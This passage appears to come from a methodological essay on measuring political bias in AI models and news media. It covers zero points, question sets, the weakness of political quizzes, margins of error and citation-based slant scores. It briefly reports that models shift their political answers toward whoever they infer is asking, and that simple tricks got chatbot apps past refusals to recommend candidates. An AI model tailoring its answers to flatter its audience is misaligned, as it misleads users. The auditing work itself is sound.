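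Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with two groups of Americans, members of Congress and voters. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and to answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. The models looked moderate on the main party axis when compared with members of Congress, but all of them were on the Democratic side when compared with voters. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Some of this difference may come from using bills for one comparison and survey questions for the other.

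Both teams required the model to answer with a one-word vote, and Aldahoul and colleagues usually told it to pretend to be a legislator or a voter. A model's default answer to an ordinary question may lean less than its vote, or in another direction. Aldahoul and colleagues also had people discuss policy issues with models that weren't told to argue a side, and detected no effect on people's views.

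### The median voter

The median voter has as many voters to the left as to the right. Groseclose and Milyo inferred this voter's position from Congress, but Puglisi and Snyder compared newspapers with voters directly. Many American states put policy questions on the ballot, and newspapers recommend how to vote on them. If 60 per cent of voters choose the liberal side and a newspaper endorses the conservative one, the newspaper is to the right of the median voter. If it endorses the liberal side, it could be on either side of the median, because many people to the right of the median voted that way too.

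The main score therefore uses only the propositions on which a newspaper disagreed with the majority. Let *R* be the number of times it took the conservative side against the majority, and *L* the number of times it took the liberal side. Then

score = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every disagreement with the public is liberal, to +1, when every one is conservative. A newspaper scores zero when it disagrees equally often in each direction, even if it disagrees often.

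Puglisi and Snyder collected 30,525 endorsements from 1996 to 2012 and used the positions of business groups, unions and similar organisations to decide which side of each proposition was conservative. The average newspaper scored 0.01, with a standard error of 0.07, so they could not distinguish the press as a whole from the median voter. Most interest groups were much further from zero. The method assumes that endorsements rarely change the result of a vote. As a check, Puglisi and Snyder dropped the close votes, where a newspaper could have mattered most, and the average was still near zero.

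If the median voter's position counts as neutral, the neutral point depends on where the voters live. In California, the median voter of San Francisco County was to the left of both the *Chronicle* and the *Examiner*, and the median voter of Orange County was to the right of the *Orange County Register*. Each paper could look biased in one direction to local voters and in the other direction to voters in the rest of the state.

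A deeper objection is that agreeing with a majority is not the same as being fair. Voters took the conservative side on 68 per cent of the propositions on gay rights, and newspapers on only 3 per cent. The newspapers were strongly slanted by the median-voter standard, and an assistant built to meet that standard would have had to side against gay rights in most of those votes.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, ran a version of this test on leading AI models, giving them the official summaries of 48 Swiss national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asking each model to vote yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48, and xAI's Grok on 29. The prompts included the title and date of each vote, so a model might have reproduced the result from its training data. Near-perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence of centrist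 judgment.

Barmettler also gave models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had answered. The models' answers were left of the parliament's centre, but on the referendums the models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. So the choice of questions can change the result even when the zero point is fixed.

### Why a single axis misplaces some issues

The near-zero average for American newspapers combines large leans in opposite directions. They scored −0.99 on gay rights. They scored +1.00 on the minimum wage because they took the conservative side on 78 per cent of propositions, while voters did so on only 14 per cent. Puglisi and Snyder's "median voter" is also a composite, since the voter in the middle on gay marriage may not be in the middle on wages.

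The same thing happens with AI models. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. The models that looked moderate on the axis that separates the parties in Congress were mostly liberal on a second axis, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights.

Some leans are not on the left-right axis. In Barmettler's study, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums. It opposed 91 per cent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 per cent of those where yes was the conservative vote. A left-right score would show almost no lean, but the model was heavily biased against change.

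An auditor should therefore set the zero point separately for each issue and publish the per-issue results beside any average. Stray and colleagues define the sides as "for" and "against" a particular policy, so they don't have to decide which side is the left.

### When the centre and the evidence disagree

Groseclose and Milyo use free trade to show that a centrist standard and an accuracy standard can conflict. In their hypothetical example, most of the facts suggest free trade is good, but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced it is bad and mostly talk about its problems. A journalist would then have to report more of the disadvantages to match the centre of Congress, but more of the advantages to represent the facts accurately. Groseclose and Milyo attribute the accuracy standard to Mullainathan and Shleifer, and suggest that journalists should perhaps pursue it first.

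They did not use it themselves because they thought it nearly impossible to apply. A researcher would have to list every fact relevant to a story and decide which experts are too obscure to count. This difficulty is serious for a year of newspapers but less so for an assistant, because the auditor chooses the questions and can ask specialists to write down the main findings on a few dozen of them. The specialists may still disagree, and their judgment then becomes part of the zero point.

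Giving each side equal space risks false balance. Groseclose and Milyo imagine a newspaper that ran equal numbers of stories calling the economy good and bad under President Clinton. Its coverage would be unbiased only if the economy was average.

Other auditors let a grader decide how much weight each view deserves. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) has language models rate articles from both online encyclopedias against a definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's policy. The definition rules out exaggerating fringe views, but unless the instructions say which views are fringe, the neutral point depends on how the grading model classifies them.

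### Symmetry between the sides

Two other candidates don't require the auditor to locate a political centre. One is equal treatment of mirrored requests. The auditor sends paired prompts from opposite sides and counts the assistant as neutral if it handles both equally well. This needs no polls or voting records. But an assistant can pass by serving both sides equally badly, and if one side's request rests on a false claim, honest answers to the two prompts should differ.

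The neutral point can also be defined as equal approval by opposing sides, which lets those sides decide what is fair instead of the auditor. Stray and colleagues restrict this standard to disputes about values. They also note that some people may prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side, which would give the majority more weight.

### When the task is a summary

If a user asks for a summary of an article, the natural zero point is the article itself. A faithful summary of a partisan editorial will show that the editorial is partisan.

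In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summarisers in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. A language model checked the 41,331 summaries sentence by sentence. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences, contradicted 2.5 per cent, and did not contain enough information to verify the rest. A language model also rated the slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

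The summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones, and 94.7 per cent of neutral articles got neutral summaries. Xia and colleagues treat the reduction in slant as an improvement, which it is if the neutral point is the middle of the scale. But if summaries are measured against the original article's slant, the less slanted ones understate how partisan the article was.

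Accurate summaries can still treat left- and right-leaning articles differently. Edge was the most accurate of the three browsers, with 88.3 per cent of sentences supported, but it toned down 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and only 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two groups about equally. All three browsers also softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference between praise and criticism may come from the way the writers expressed their views. An auditor could test this by comparing the change from article to summary for left- and right-leaning articles that were equally slanted to begin with.

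Toning down can also affect some parties more than others. *Polistemics* (2026), which examines how models relay political content, found that parties lost more of their rhetoric when it was further from the models' usual neutral tone. In Germany, the centre-left SPD lost the least. The right-wing AfD stood out most. Hiding the party names helped the AfD more than any other party, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to its name.

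### One answer, six zero points

Suppose that 65 per cent of a country's voters and 45 per cent of its legislators support a higher minimum wage. A user asks an assistant whether the wage should rise. The assistant gives reasons on both sides and concludes that a rise would be sensible. It also says that past rises eliminated no jobs, although studies have found mixed results. This example and the other details in the table are invented.

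| Zero point | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the legislature | Most legislators do not support a rise | Leans towards a rise |
| Median voter | Most voters support a rise | No lean shown |
| Weight of evidence | The answer treats a disputed finding as settled | Overstates the case for a rise |
| Mirrored requests | The assistant writes equally good speeches for and against | Neutral |
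| Equal approval | Supporters' approval score is 0.85, opponents' is 0.45 | Leans towards a rise |
| Source article | The user did not supply one | Does not apply |

The average approval score across all voters would be 0.71, so a survey that did not separate supporters from opponents would make the answer look widely acceptable. The verdicts change again if the auditor measures how much of the answer argues for each side instead of what it concludes. If 60 per cent of the argument is for a rise, that is 5 percentage points below supporters' share of the voters, 15 above their share of the legislators, and 10 above an even split.

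Once an auditor has split a question into facts and values, the weight of evidence is the best zero point for the facts, and the two symmetry standards are the best for the values. The auditor should judge summaries against the source article. A zero point based on the majority would let an assistant favor the larger side, but an assistant that serves people on both sides should be fair to the minority too. The legislature and the median voter are still useful for describing where an assistant stands, as long as the auditor names the country, the years and the chamber or electorate.

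## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

An auditor needs answers to compare with the zero point. An assistant has no archive like a newspaper's, so the auditor has to generate the text by asking it questions before measuring it, and the choice of questions can determine the result.

A chatbot's measured politics can depend on the test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. On the Political Compass Test, Grok had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, but its answers to the Pew Research Center's quiz made it an "establishment liberal". The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports a similar mismatch in a Danish study. Chatbots that filled in a questionnaire for election candidates came out at the centre or to its left. But when the researchers described fictitious voters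 and asked which party would suit them, the chatbots recommended three parties unusually often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance.

### Question sets in use

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for the test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), five on each of 100 topics. It took the topics from the main US party platforms and from cultural disputes such as parenting. For each topic, one question is neutral, two lean slightly left or right, and two are charged prompts, meaning questions with strongly political or emotional wording. For example, the charged conservative question about the border opens with "Our country is being invaded".

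This design can show whether an assistant stays balanced when the user is angry. It is weaker for comparing the two sides, because the five wordings are five different questions. On family values, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", which calls for evidence, while the charged liberal one is about why conservatives "weaponize" those values. If the answers score differently, the cause could be the slant of the wording or the subject of the question. OpenAI published only sample prompts, and Brookings objects that outsiders cannot reproduce the test.

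OpenAI also sampled real ChatGPT traffic, which no outside auditor can do, and scored the responses. It estimated that under 0.01 per cent of all responses, political or not, showed signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include arguing a case, writing a persuasive essay and telling a funny story. The two requests in a pair differ only in their politics, so a difference in treatment is easier to attribute to politics. But many of the tasks ask for help with one side's case, so a good score shows that the assistant helps both sides equally and is weaker evidence of how it responds by default. Anthropic released its prompts, so anyone can check how well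 the pairs match.

The Berkeley set from Stray and colleagues has 200 prompts: 20 issues, five levels of charge from "strongly for" to "strongly against", and two prompts at each level. For each issue, the researchers looked through old opinion polls for a question that captured the main disagreement. On gun control, they followed wording that pollsters had used in 39 surveys since 1993. They then searched Reddit for posts at each level and edited them lightly. They found no neutral post on school vouchers, so they wrote their own. The wording comes from real people, although they were addressing other people and not an assistant. Reddit's users lean left, according to Brookings. Fixing the number of prompts at each level keeps this from affecting how many each side gets, but it can't ensure that both sides' prompts are equally well written.

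Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, used prompts closer to actual use. They started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to language models, kept the 32,100 about politics, and grouped these into 212 issues. Annotators made 3,916 templates from the requests for help with writing, replacing the subject with a blank and leaving the typing errors in. Combining every template with every issue, in three framings, gives about 2.5 million prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), the paper behind the Chalmers test in Sweden, also combines issues with writing tasks. Neither set of prompts covers requests that only ask for information.

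The cheapest method is to have a model write the questions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate 2,000 questions and label the wording of each as left, right or neutral. Questions written this way reflect the model's idea of how conservatives and liberals talk, so people from both sides should check a sample.

For most audits, questions from real users are the best way to test the default response. Adding mirrored pairs helps to compare how the assistant treats the two sides.

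### Why political quizzes are weak evidence

Many early studies gave models a ready-made quiz, most often the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that 10 had pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of the 10 models they tried never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers that the test could not score, 63 gave arguments on both sides. Forcing a choice therefore discards behaviour that an auditor of neutrality wants to observe.

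The scores also depended on how the questions were asked. Small changes to the opening question, such as asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion", moved two models by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. When the researchers had those two models write blog posts and opinion pieces about the propositions, about one in three answers changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and none changed the other way. These models were from 2023. The writing prompts still required a clear stance, so even the open answers were not default responses.

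In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight small and medium-sized models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other conditions. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the scores shifted with the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In their design, random answers average out to the exact centre of the chart, so a model that barely responds to the content of the questions can appear moderate.

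Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 partisan survey questions to six models. Without information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. The equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent. When the researchers asked models who was likely to be asking an ordinary quiz question, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

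Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under the standard prompt is real. The models may also have read the conservative sentence as a request for a conservative answer, which is a little different from flattering the user. Either way, a quiz score measures how a model answers a questionnaire from someone who looks like a researcher, and few users look like researchers.

A forced choice can also produce a lean that ordinary users never see. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of 479 US election races, three times per race. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97 per cent of the time when it named a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92 per cent of the time. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає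 республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users experience. Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, said that simple tricks got the apps to make largely the same recommendations. The result is a fair warning to companies that build products on these models, but it doesn't measure how the apps respond by default.

Quizzes are still useful for comparing models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends them as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, but says they are not evidence about unconstrained answers. Barmettler cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variance in scores and the phrasing under 2 per cent. This result is in tension with other findings that scores are fragile, but it suggests that a quiz given in one fixed way can be used to rank models or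 detect a change between versions.

### Sorting questions into facts and values

An auditor who tests facts and values separately has to label each question before collecting any answers. Stray and colleagues, for example, treat whether climate change is occurring as a question of fact and whether to tax carbon as a question of values. Many questions contain both, and the following procedure is one way to separate them.

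1. Split the question into parts. "Should we tax carbon to slow global warming?" contains at least three: whether human emissions warm the planet, how much a given tax would cut them, and whether the cut is worth higher fuel prices.
2. For each part, ask whether people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree. If they could, it is a question of value.
3. Check the factual parts against sources named in advance, such as national academies, official statistics and systematic reviews. If these agree, the fact is settled, as with human emissions and warming. If they conflict, it is contested, as with the size of the tax's effect.
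4. Check the value parts against opinion polls. If each side has substantial support, the value is contested, as with the trade-off between emissions and fuel prices.
5. Have two people of opposing politics label every part separately.

To define "substantial", Stray and colleagues point to a rule from voting theory: if an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population deserves one of them. With room for four positions, the threshold is 25 per cent.

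The auditor should leave uncontested questions of value out of the neutrality score. For example, about 25 of the 212 issues in IssueBench concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and most people would want an assistant to be consistently negative about them.

When the two labellers disagree, the one who objects should have to produce a listed source or a poll. Otherwise a partisan could turn any settled fact into a contested one just by disputing it. If they still disagree, the auditor should score the question under both labels and publish both results. An assistant that passes under only one label has not clearly passed. In IssueBench a third person settled disagreements between labellers, but those labellers were deciding whether a prompt was political, which is less likely to divide people by party.

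With this procedure, some of the argument shifts to which sources belong on the list. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really about whom to trust and how to interpret the evidence. The auditor still has to choose the sources, but can publish the list before anyone knows which answers it will favour.

### Topics, weights and agenda bias

A newspaper can report every story fairly and still help one party by running more stories on subjects that favor that party. Researchers call this agenda bias. The person who picks the topics for an audit can introduce the same bias.

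If an assistant leans 12 points left on some topics and 8 points right on others, a list with six topics of the first kind and four of the second gives an average lean of 4 points left. Replacing two topics of the first kind with two of the second brings the average to zero. This could easily happen in practice. Stray and colleagues found that most models' default answers pleased liberals more overall, but pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and hate speech.

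Auditors can guard against bias in the choice of topics by using a selection rule that leaves them no discretion. Chen and colleagues used every motion that a parliament voted on in a given period. Barmettler started with all 50 Swiss federal votes from a five-year period and dropped two because their format did not fit. With such a rule, the people who tabled the motions or gathered the signatures determine the topics. Auditors can also take equal numbers of topics from each party's platform.

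The result also depends on how topics are weighted. Anthropic weights all its pairs equally, but says that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. Equal weighting gives more influence to issues with more topics on the list, so if immigration has five topics and health care has one, immigration counts five times as much. An auditor should set the weights in advance and report the result both with equal weights and with weights based on polls of which issues matter most.

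A list of questions can also be unbalanced if agreeing usually means taking the same political side. In the Berkeley set, supporting the proposition is the liberal position on at least 13 of the 20 issues. This does little harm there, because the researchers measured people's approval of answers. But an auditor who reused the list to count how often an assistant supports each proposition could mistake a general tendency to say no for conservatism. Grok showed this tendency in Barmettler's test, where it opposed nearly every referendum proposal.

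Finally, a few questions should let the assistant choose the subject, such as "What are the most important issues in this election?" The answer is the assistant's closest equivalent to a newspaper's front page. Parikh expects answers to such questions to reveal hidden leanings.

### Settings to fix and report

The same question can get a different answer from the same company's product if the conditions change. An auditor should record at least these:

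- **Model version and date.** Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, often refused.
- **Product or API.** An API is the interface through which developers' software reaches a model, without the app around it. Convovo's test shows how far the two can differ.
- **System prompt.** These are the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins. Anthropic found that they can appreciably change even-handedness. In its own comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama had theirs, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.
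- **Web search.** OpenAI left search out of its test. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Since Convovo changed two things at once, nobody can tell which one mattered.
- **Memory.** ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Princeton researchers had 160 users ask election questions in their own accounts, as described in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Turning memory on moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party. The effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but an audit with a blank account would miss it.
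- **Language.** In Barmettler's referendum test, consistency across Switzerland's four national languages ranged from 50 per cent for Mistral's model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.
- **Number of turns.** Anthropic scored one reply to one short prompt. A lean that builds up over a long conversation would not appear in such a test.
- **Repeated runs.** Brookings asked each question three times and used the most common answer. One chatbot, Gab's Arya, varied on 42.5 per cent of the questions, which the most common answer conceals.

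### How many questions are enough

Suppose that 30 per cent of an assistant's answers turn out to be one-sided. The auditor wants to know how far that figure might be off because of the particular questions in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible ones. For a rate *p* and *n* independent questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is

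1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and 24 questions, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 per cent. With 1,350 questions, the margin is about 2.4 points.

The smaller margin understates the uncertainty for a set like Anthropic's, because nine tasks on one topic are not independent. An assistant that argues badly against gun control may also write a bad essay against it. Miller recommends a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. The table gives the two extremes for a 30 per cent rate, and the true margin will lie between them.

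| Question set | Topics | Questions | Margin if all questions are independent | Margin if answers on a topic always match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 24 | 24 | ±18 points | ±18 points |
| Berkeley | 20 | 200 | ±6.4 | ±20 |
| OpenAI | 100 | about 500 | ±4.0 | ±9.0 |
| Anthropic | 150 | 1,350 pairs | ±2.4 | ±7.3 |

None of these margins accounts for bias in the choice of topics. Auditors usually pick topics by hand, and adding more badly chosen topics makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

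Rerunning the same questions helps less than it seems to. Miller splits the uncertainty into the variance between questions, *B*, and the average variance between repeated answers to one question, *W*. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. If 30 per cent of the questions always get a one-sided answer and the rest never do, *W* is zero and reruns don't reduce the margin of error. An auditor who ran 24 such questions 100 times each and treated the 2,400 answers as independent would report a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, when the real one was still 18.

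If the variance divides equally between the two sources, five runs of 24 questions give a margin of about 14 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 13. Collecting 120 answers from 120 separate topics instead would give a margin of about 8. A few runs per question are still useful because they show how unstable the answers are. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that when a model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

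Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the variation, unless the low setting is what the auditor wants to study. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. If a question gets a one-sided answer 40 per cent of the time in normal use, the model may still give the balanced answer every time at zero temperature, and the audit would miss the one-sided answers that users receive.

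## Scoring the sources an answer cites

A reporter who wants to make an argument in a news story can find an expert to make it. Groseclose and Milyo open their study of American news with a case from a 1973 book about campaign reporters. Editors in Los Angeles rejected a reporter's article as opinion, then told him to get other people to draw the same conclusions and write the article in their words. An assistant can similarly make an argument by linking to sources that make it. Citation-based measures are meant to detect this kind of slant.

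### Counting citations in Congress and in the news

Groseclose and Milyo started from a list of 200 prominent American think tanks and policy groups, including the Brookings Institution, the National Rifle Association and the Sierra Club. They searched the record of congressional debates from 1993 to 2002 for members who cited one of these groups, and noted each member's adjusted ADA score. They then looked for the same groups in the news stories of 20 outlets, leaving out editorials, letters and book reviews. For each outlet, they chose a period that they expected to yield at least 300 citations. The period was four months for the *Wall Street Journal* and more than 13 years for the *CBS Evening News*.

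The coders counted remarks that a group supported a bill, but not reports that a group had filed a lawsuit or held its convention, unless the report also quoted the group's views or a fact relevant to national policy. They dropped citations in which the speaker mentioned a group only to criticise it, which made up about 5 per cent of citations in Congress and 1 per cent in the media. They also dropped citations with an ideological label, such as "even the conservative Heritage Foundation", which made up about 2 per cent in Congress and 5 per cent in the media. The aim was to keep only citations that treated the group as a disinterested expert. Because some of the coding required judgment, supporters of Al Gore did about half of it and supporters of George W. Bush did the other half.

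Excluding labelled citations affected the results, because outlets did not label both sides equally. The *New York Times* and CBS labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones, and Fox News' *Special Report* tended to do the opposite. When Groseclose and Milyo put the labelled citations back, the *Times* moved 3.8 points to the right, CBS 1.6 points to the right, and Fox 1.8 points to the left. They regard uneven labelling as a form of slant. An auditor can count labels in an assistant's answers separately, for example by comparing how often it calls the Heritage Foundation "conservative" with how often it calls an equally partisan group on the left "liberal".

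### From citation counts to a score

To match outlets with legislators, Groseclose and Milyo assume that a legislator with an adjusted ADA score of *x* gets a benefit from citing group *j* equal to *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*, plus a random amount. The number *b*ⱼ measures how much more attractive the group becomes as the person citing it becomes more liberal. The number *a*ⱼ covers everything unrelated to ideology, such as a reputation for careful research. With a standard assumption about the random part, the chance that a citation goes to group *j* is

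exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. For a news outlet the formula is the same, except that *x* is unknown. The legislators' scores are known, so their citations reveal the *a* and *b* of each group, and these in turn reveal which *x* best fits the outlet's citations. Groseclose and Milyo estimated everything together, choosing the values that made the observed citations most probable. To save computing time, they estimated separate values for the 44 groups that the media cited most and merged the rest into six blocks.

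Adding the same constant to every *b* changes none of the probabilities, so the model can place groups only relative to one another. Brookings had a *b* of 0.038 and the American Enterprise Institute 0.026, so Brookings appeals more to liberals than the Institute does, but we can't tell from *b* alone whether either is left or right of centre.

With only two groups, A and B, the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose that the citations in Congress show that the log-odds of citing B over A are −2.5 + 0.05*x*. A legislator who scores 50 then cites the two equally often, one who scores 20 cites B about 18 per cent of the time, and one who scores 80 cites it about 82 per cent of the time. A newspaper that cites B twice as often as A has log-odds of ln 2, or 0.69, so its score is

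*x* = (0.69 + 2.5) / 0.05 ≈ 64

The reliability of the score of 64 depends on the number of citations. If a share *p* of *n* independent citations goes to B, and we treat the figures from Congress as exact, the standard error of the score is about 1 / (0.05 × √(*np*(1 − *p*))).

| Citations, two to one for B | Standard error | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 points | 30 to 98 |
| 30 | 8 points | 49 to 79 |
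| 300 | 2.5 points | 59 to 69 |

A single answer from an assistant might contain about six citations, which give a range of scores from that of a moderate Republican to those of the most liberal Democrats in Congress. This method therefore can't score a single answer, and an auditor has to pool hundreds of citations.

Even then, the standard errors are too small if the citations are not independent. Groseclose and Milyo had this problem when they tried counting sentences instead of citations, because one long quotation then counted many times. The little-known Alexis de Tocqueville Institute rose from the 58th most cited group in Congress to the 13th, and the *Washington Times* scored as more liberal than ABC's *Good Morning America*. Links in an assistant's answer have a similar problem, since one search often produces several. The correction for clustered questions also works here, with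 each topic treated as a cluster.

### Twenty outlets among the legislators

Groseclose and Milyo's 20 outlets averaged 62.6, compared with a centre of 50.1. The average Republican in Congress scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3. The table lists some of the outlets beside legislators with similar scores.

| Outlet | Score | A legislator nearby |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Times* | 35.4 | Rick Lazio, Republican (35.8) |
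| Fox News' *Special Report* | 39.7 | Susan Collins, Republican (39.3) |
| *NewsHour with Jim Lehrer* | 55.8 | Christopher Shays, Republican (54.6) |
| *Drudge Report* | 60.4 | John Breaux, Democrat (59.5) |
| NPR's *Morning Edition* | 66.3 | Constance Morella, Republican (68.2) |
| *New York Times* | 73.7 | Joe Lieberman, Democrat (74.2) |
| *Wall Street Journal*, news pages | 85.1 | John Kerry, Democrat (87.6) |

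The order mostly matches what American readers would expect. The main exception is the *Wall Street Journal*. Groseclose and Milyo defend its score by pointing out that they excluded its conservative editorial page, that more Democrats than Republicans said they trusted the paper, and that a study of economic headlines also put its news pages on the left.

Of the 20 outlets, the *Drudge Report*, a website with a conservative reputation, is the most similar to an assistant that searches the web. The researchers found 311 citations there, but only five were in items that Matt Drudge had written himself. The rest were in articles on other sites that he linked to. The site's score of 60.4 therefore describes those articles and reveals little about his own writing. Similarly, a score computed from an assistant's links describes the sources it links to and reveals little about the text it writes.

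Two of the policy groups also had unexpected scores. One was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which most Americans would place on the left. It had an average score of 49.8 among the legislators who cited it. The ACLU had opposed a bill to restrict campaign finance, and conservatives who also opposed the bill quoted it. Senator Mitch McConnell accounted for just over an eighth of its citations in Congress, and without him the average rises to 55.9. The study included so many groups that leaving out the ACLU moved the average outlet by only 0.2 points. In a small audit, though, one topic could put an organisation on the wrong side of the political spectrum.

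The RAND Corporation, a research institute that aims to be politically centrist, scored 60.4, which is mildly liberal. Some of its employees told Groseclose and Milyo that they were not surprised. RAND's more conservative scholars tend to work on military studies, which are often technical and sometimes secret, so politicians and reporters mostly cite the domestic work of its more liberal scholars. Groseclose and Milyo argue that this causes no error, because Congress and the press cite the same part of RAND. Their argument may not apply to an assistant. If it answers a question about missile defence from one of RAND's military studies, that study will still count as mildly liberal.

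### Whether reporters cite for the same reasons as legislators

Some critics misunderstood the method when they objected that its list of 200 groups might contain too many from one side. Groseclose and Milyo reply that an unbalanced list affects Congress and the press alike. They compare it to a study of height and arm length, in which a sample with too many tall people would still show that arms are about half as long as bodies. Similarly, if Democrats got less time to speak, they would cite groups less often, but each group's share of a member's citations would stay the same.

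Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, disputes that reporters and legislators choose whom to cite in the same way, as those replies assume. Politicians look for support, whereas reporters often need someone who understands the subject. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist organisations, reporters will cite those organisations more than Congress does, and the method will count the difference as slant. His example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the third most cited group in the news sample. A story about racism may quote it without quoting an opponent, and few readers would expect the story to include one.

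Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated this objection. They point out that the error could run in either direction, depending on which side has the better experts and who cares more about expertise. They added three rough signs of scholarly quality to the model, which were whether a group's website invites visitors to join, whether its staff have titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whether its office is away from K Street, where Washington's lobbyists cluster. The average outlet's score moved by no more than three points. Nyhan answers that some conservative groups have copied the look of scholarly institutes without the scholarship. By the first two signs, the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, belongs in the same category as RAND. Groseclose and Milyo's test therefore shows that these three signs make little difference, but it leaves open how much expertise matters.

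A group's publicity work can also affect the score. The Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into persuading legislators, and if it succeeds, Congress will cite it more than the press does even if the press is fair. In *Left Turn*, a 2011 book built on the study, Groseclose responds that his scores agree with the phrase-based scores of Gentzkow and Shapiro, and that such worries therefore do not matter in practice. Nyhan checked the six outlets that appear in both studies. The correlation is 0.36 for all six and 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose thinks the phrase study miscoded. Leaving out the *Washington Times* instead makes it −0.90. Six outlets are too few to show whether the two sets of scores agree, since removing one can reverse the result.

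The dates of the data are a further weakness. The researchers covered ten years of Congress but less than a year of several newspapers, mostly in the months after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Stories from that period often quoted Bush administration officials. If a reporter balanced an official with someone from Amnesty International, the method counted only the Amnesty citation, and the balanced story looked liberal. Nyhan also cites John Gasper, who found that the outlets' scores were not stable over time.

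Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, object that citations are a very indirect sign of slant. A citation only suggests that the writer may share the source's views. An auditor could instead count how many guests from each party appear on a programme, or how often a newspaper prints "death tax", both of which reach the audience and might influence it. To estimate slant from citations, the researcher has to infer legislators' positions from their votes, policy groups' positions from those of the legislators, and outlets' positions from those of the groups, and each step can introduce error. The method also uses legislators and policy groups as a baseline, although either could be unrepresentative. A mildly left-of-centre politician might cite a centrist group only because the alternatives are worse.

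They add that Groseclose uses "bias" to mean both that the media misrepresent the world and that they fail to reflect the public's opinions. In the original paper, Groseclose and Milyo address this by stating that their measure has nothing to do with accuracy or honesty, and they invite readers who dislike the word "bias" to substitute "slant". The criticism is stronger against the book, which uses the scores to estimate how Americans would vote if the media did not influence them.

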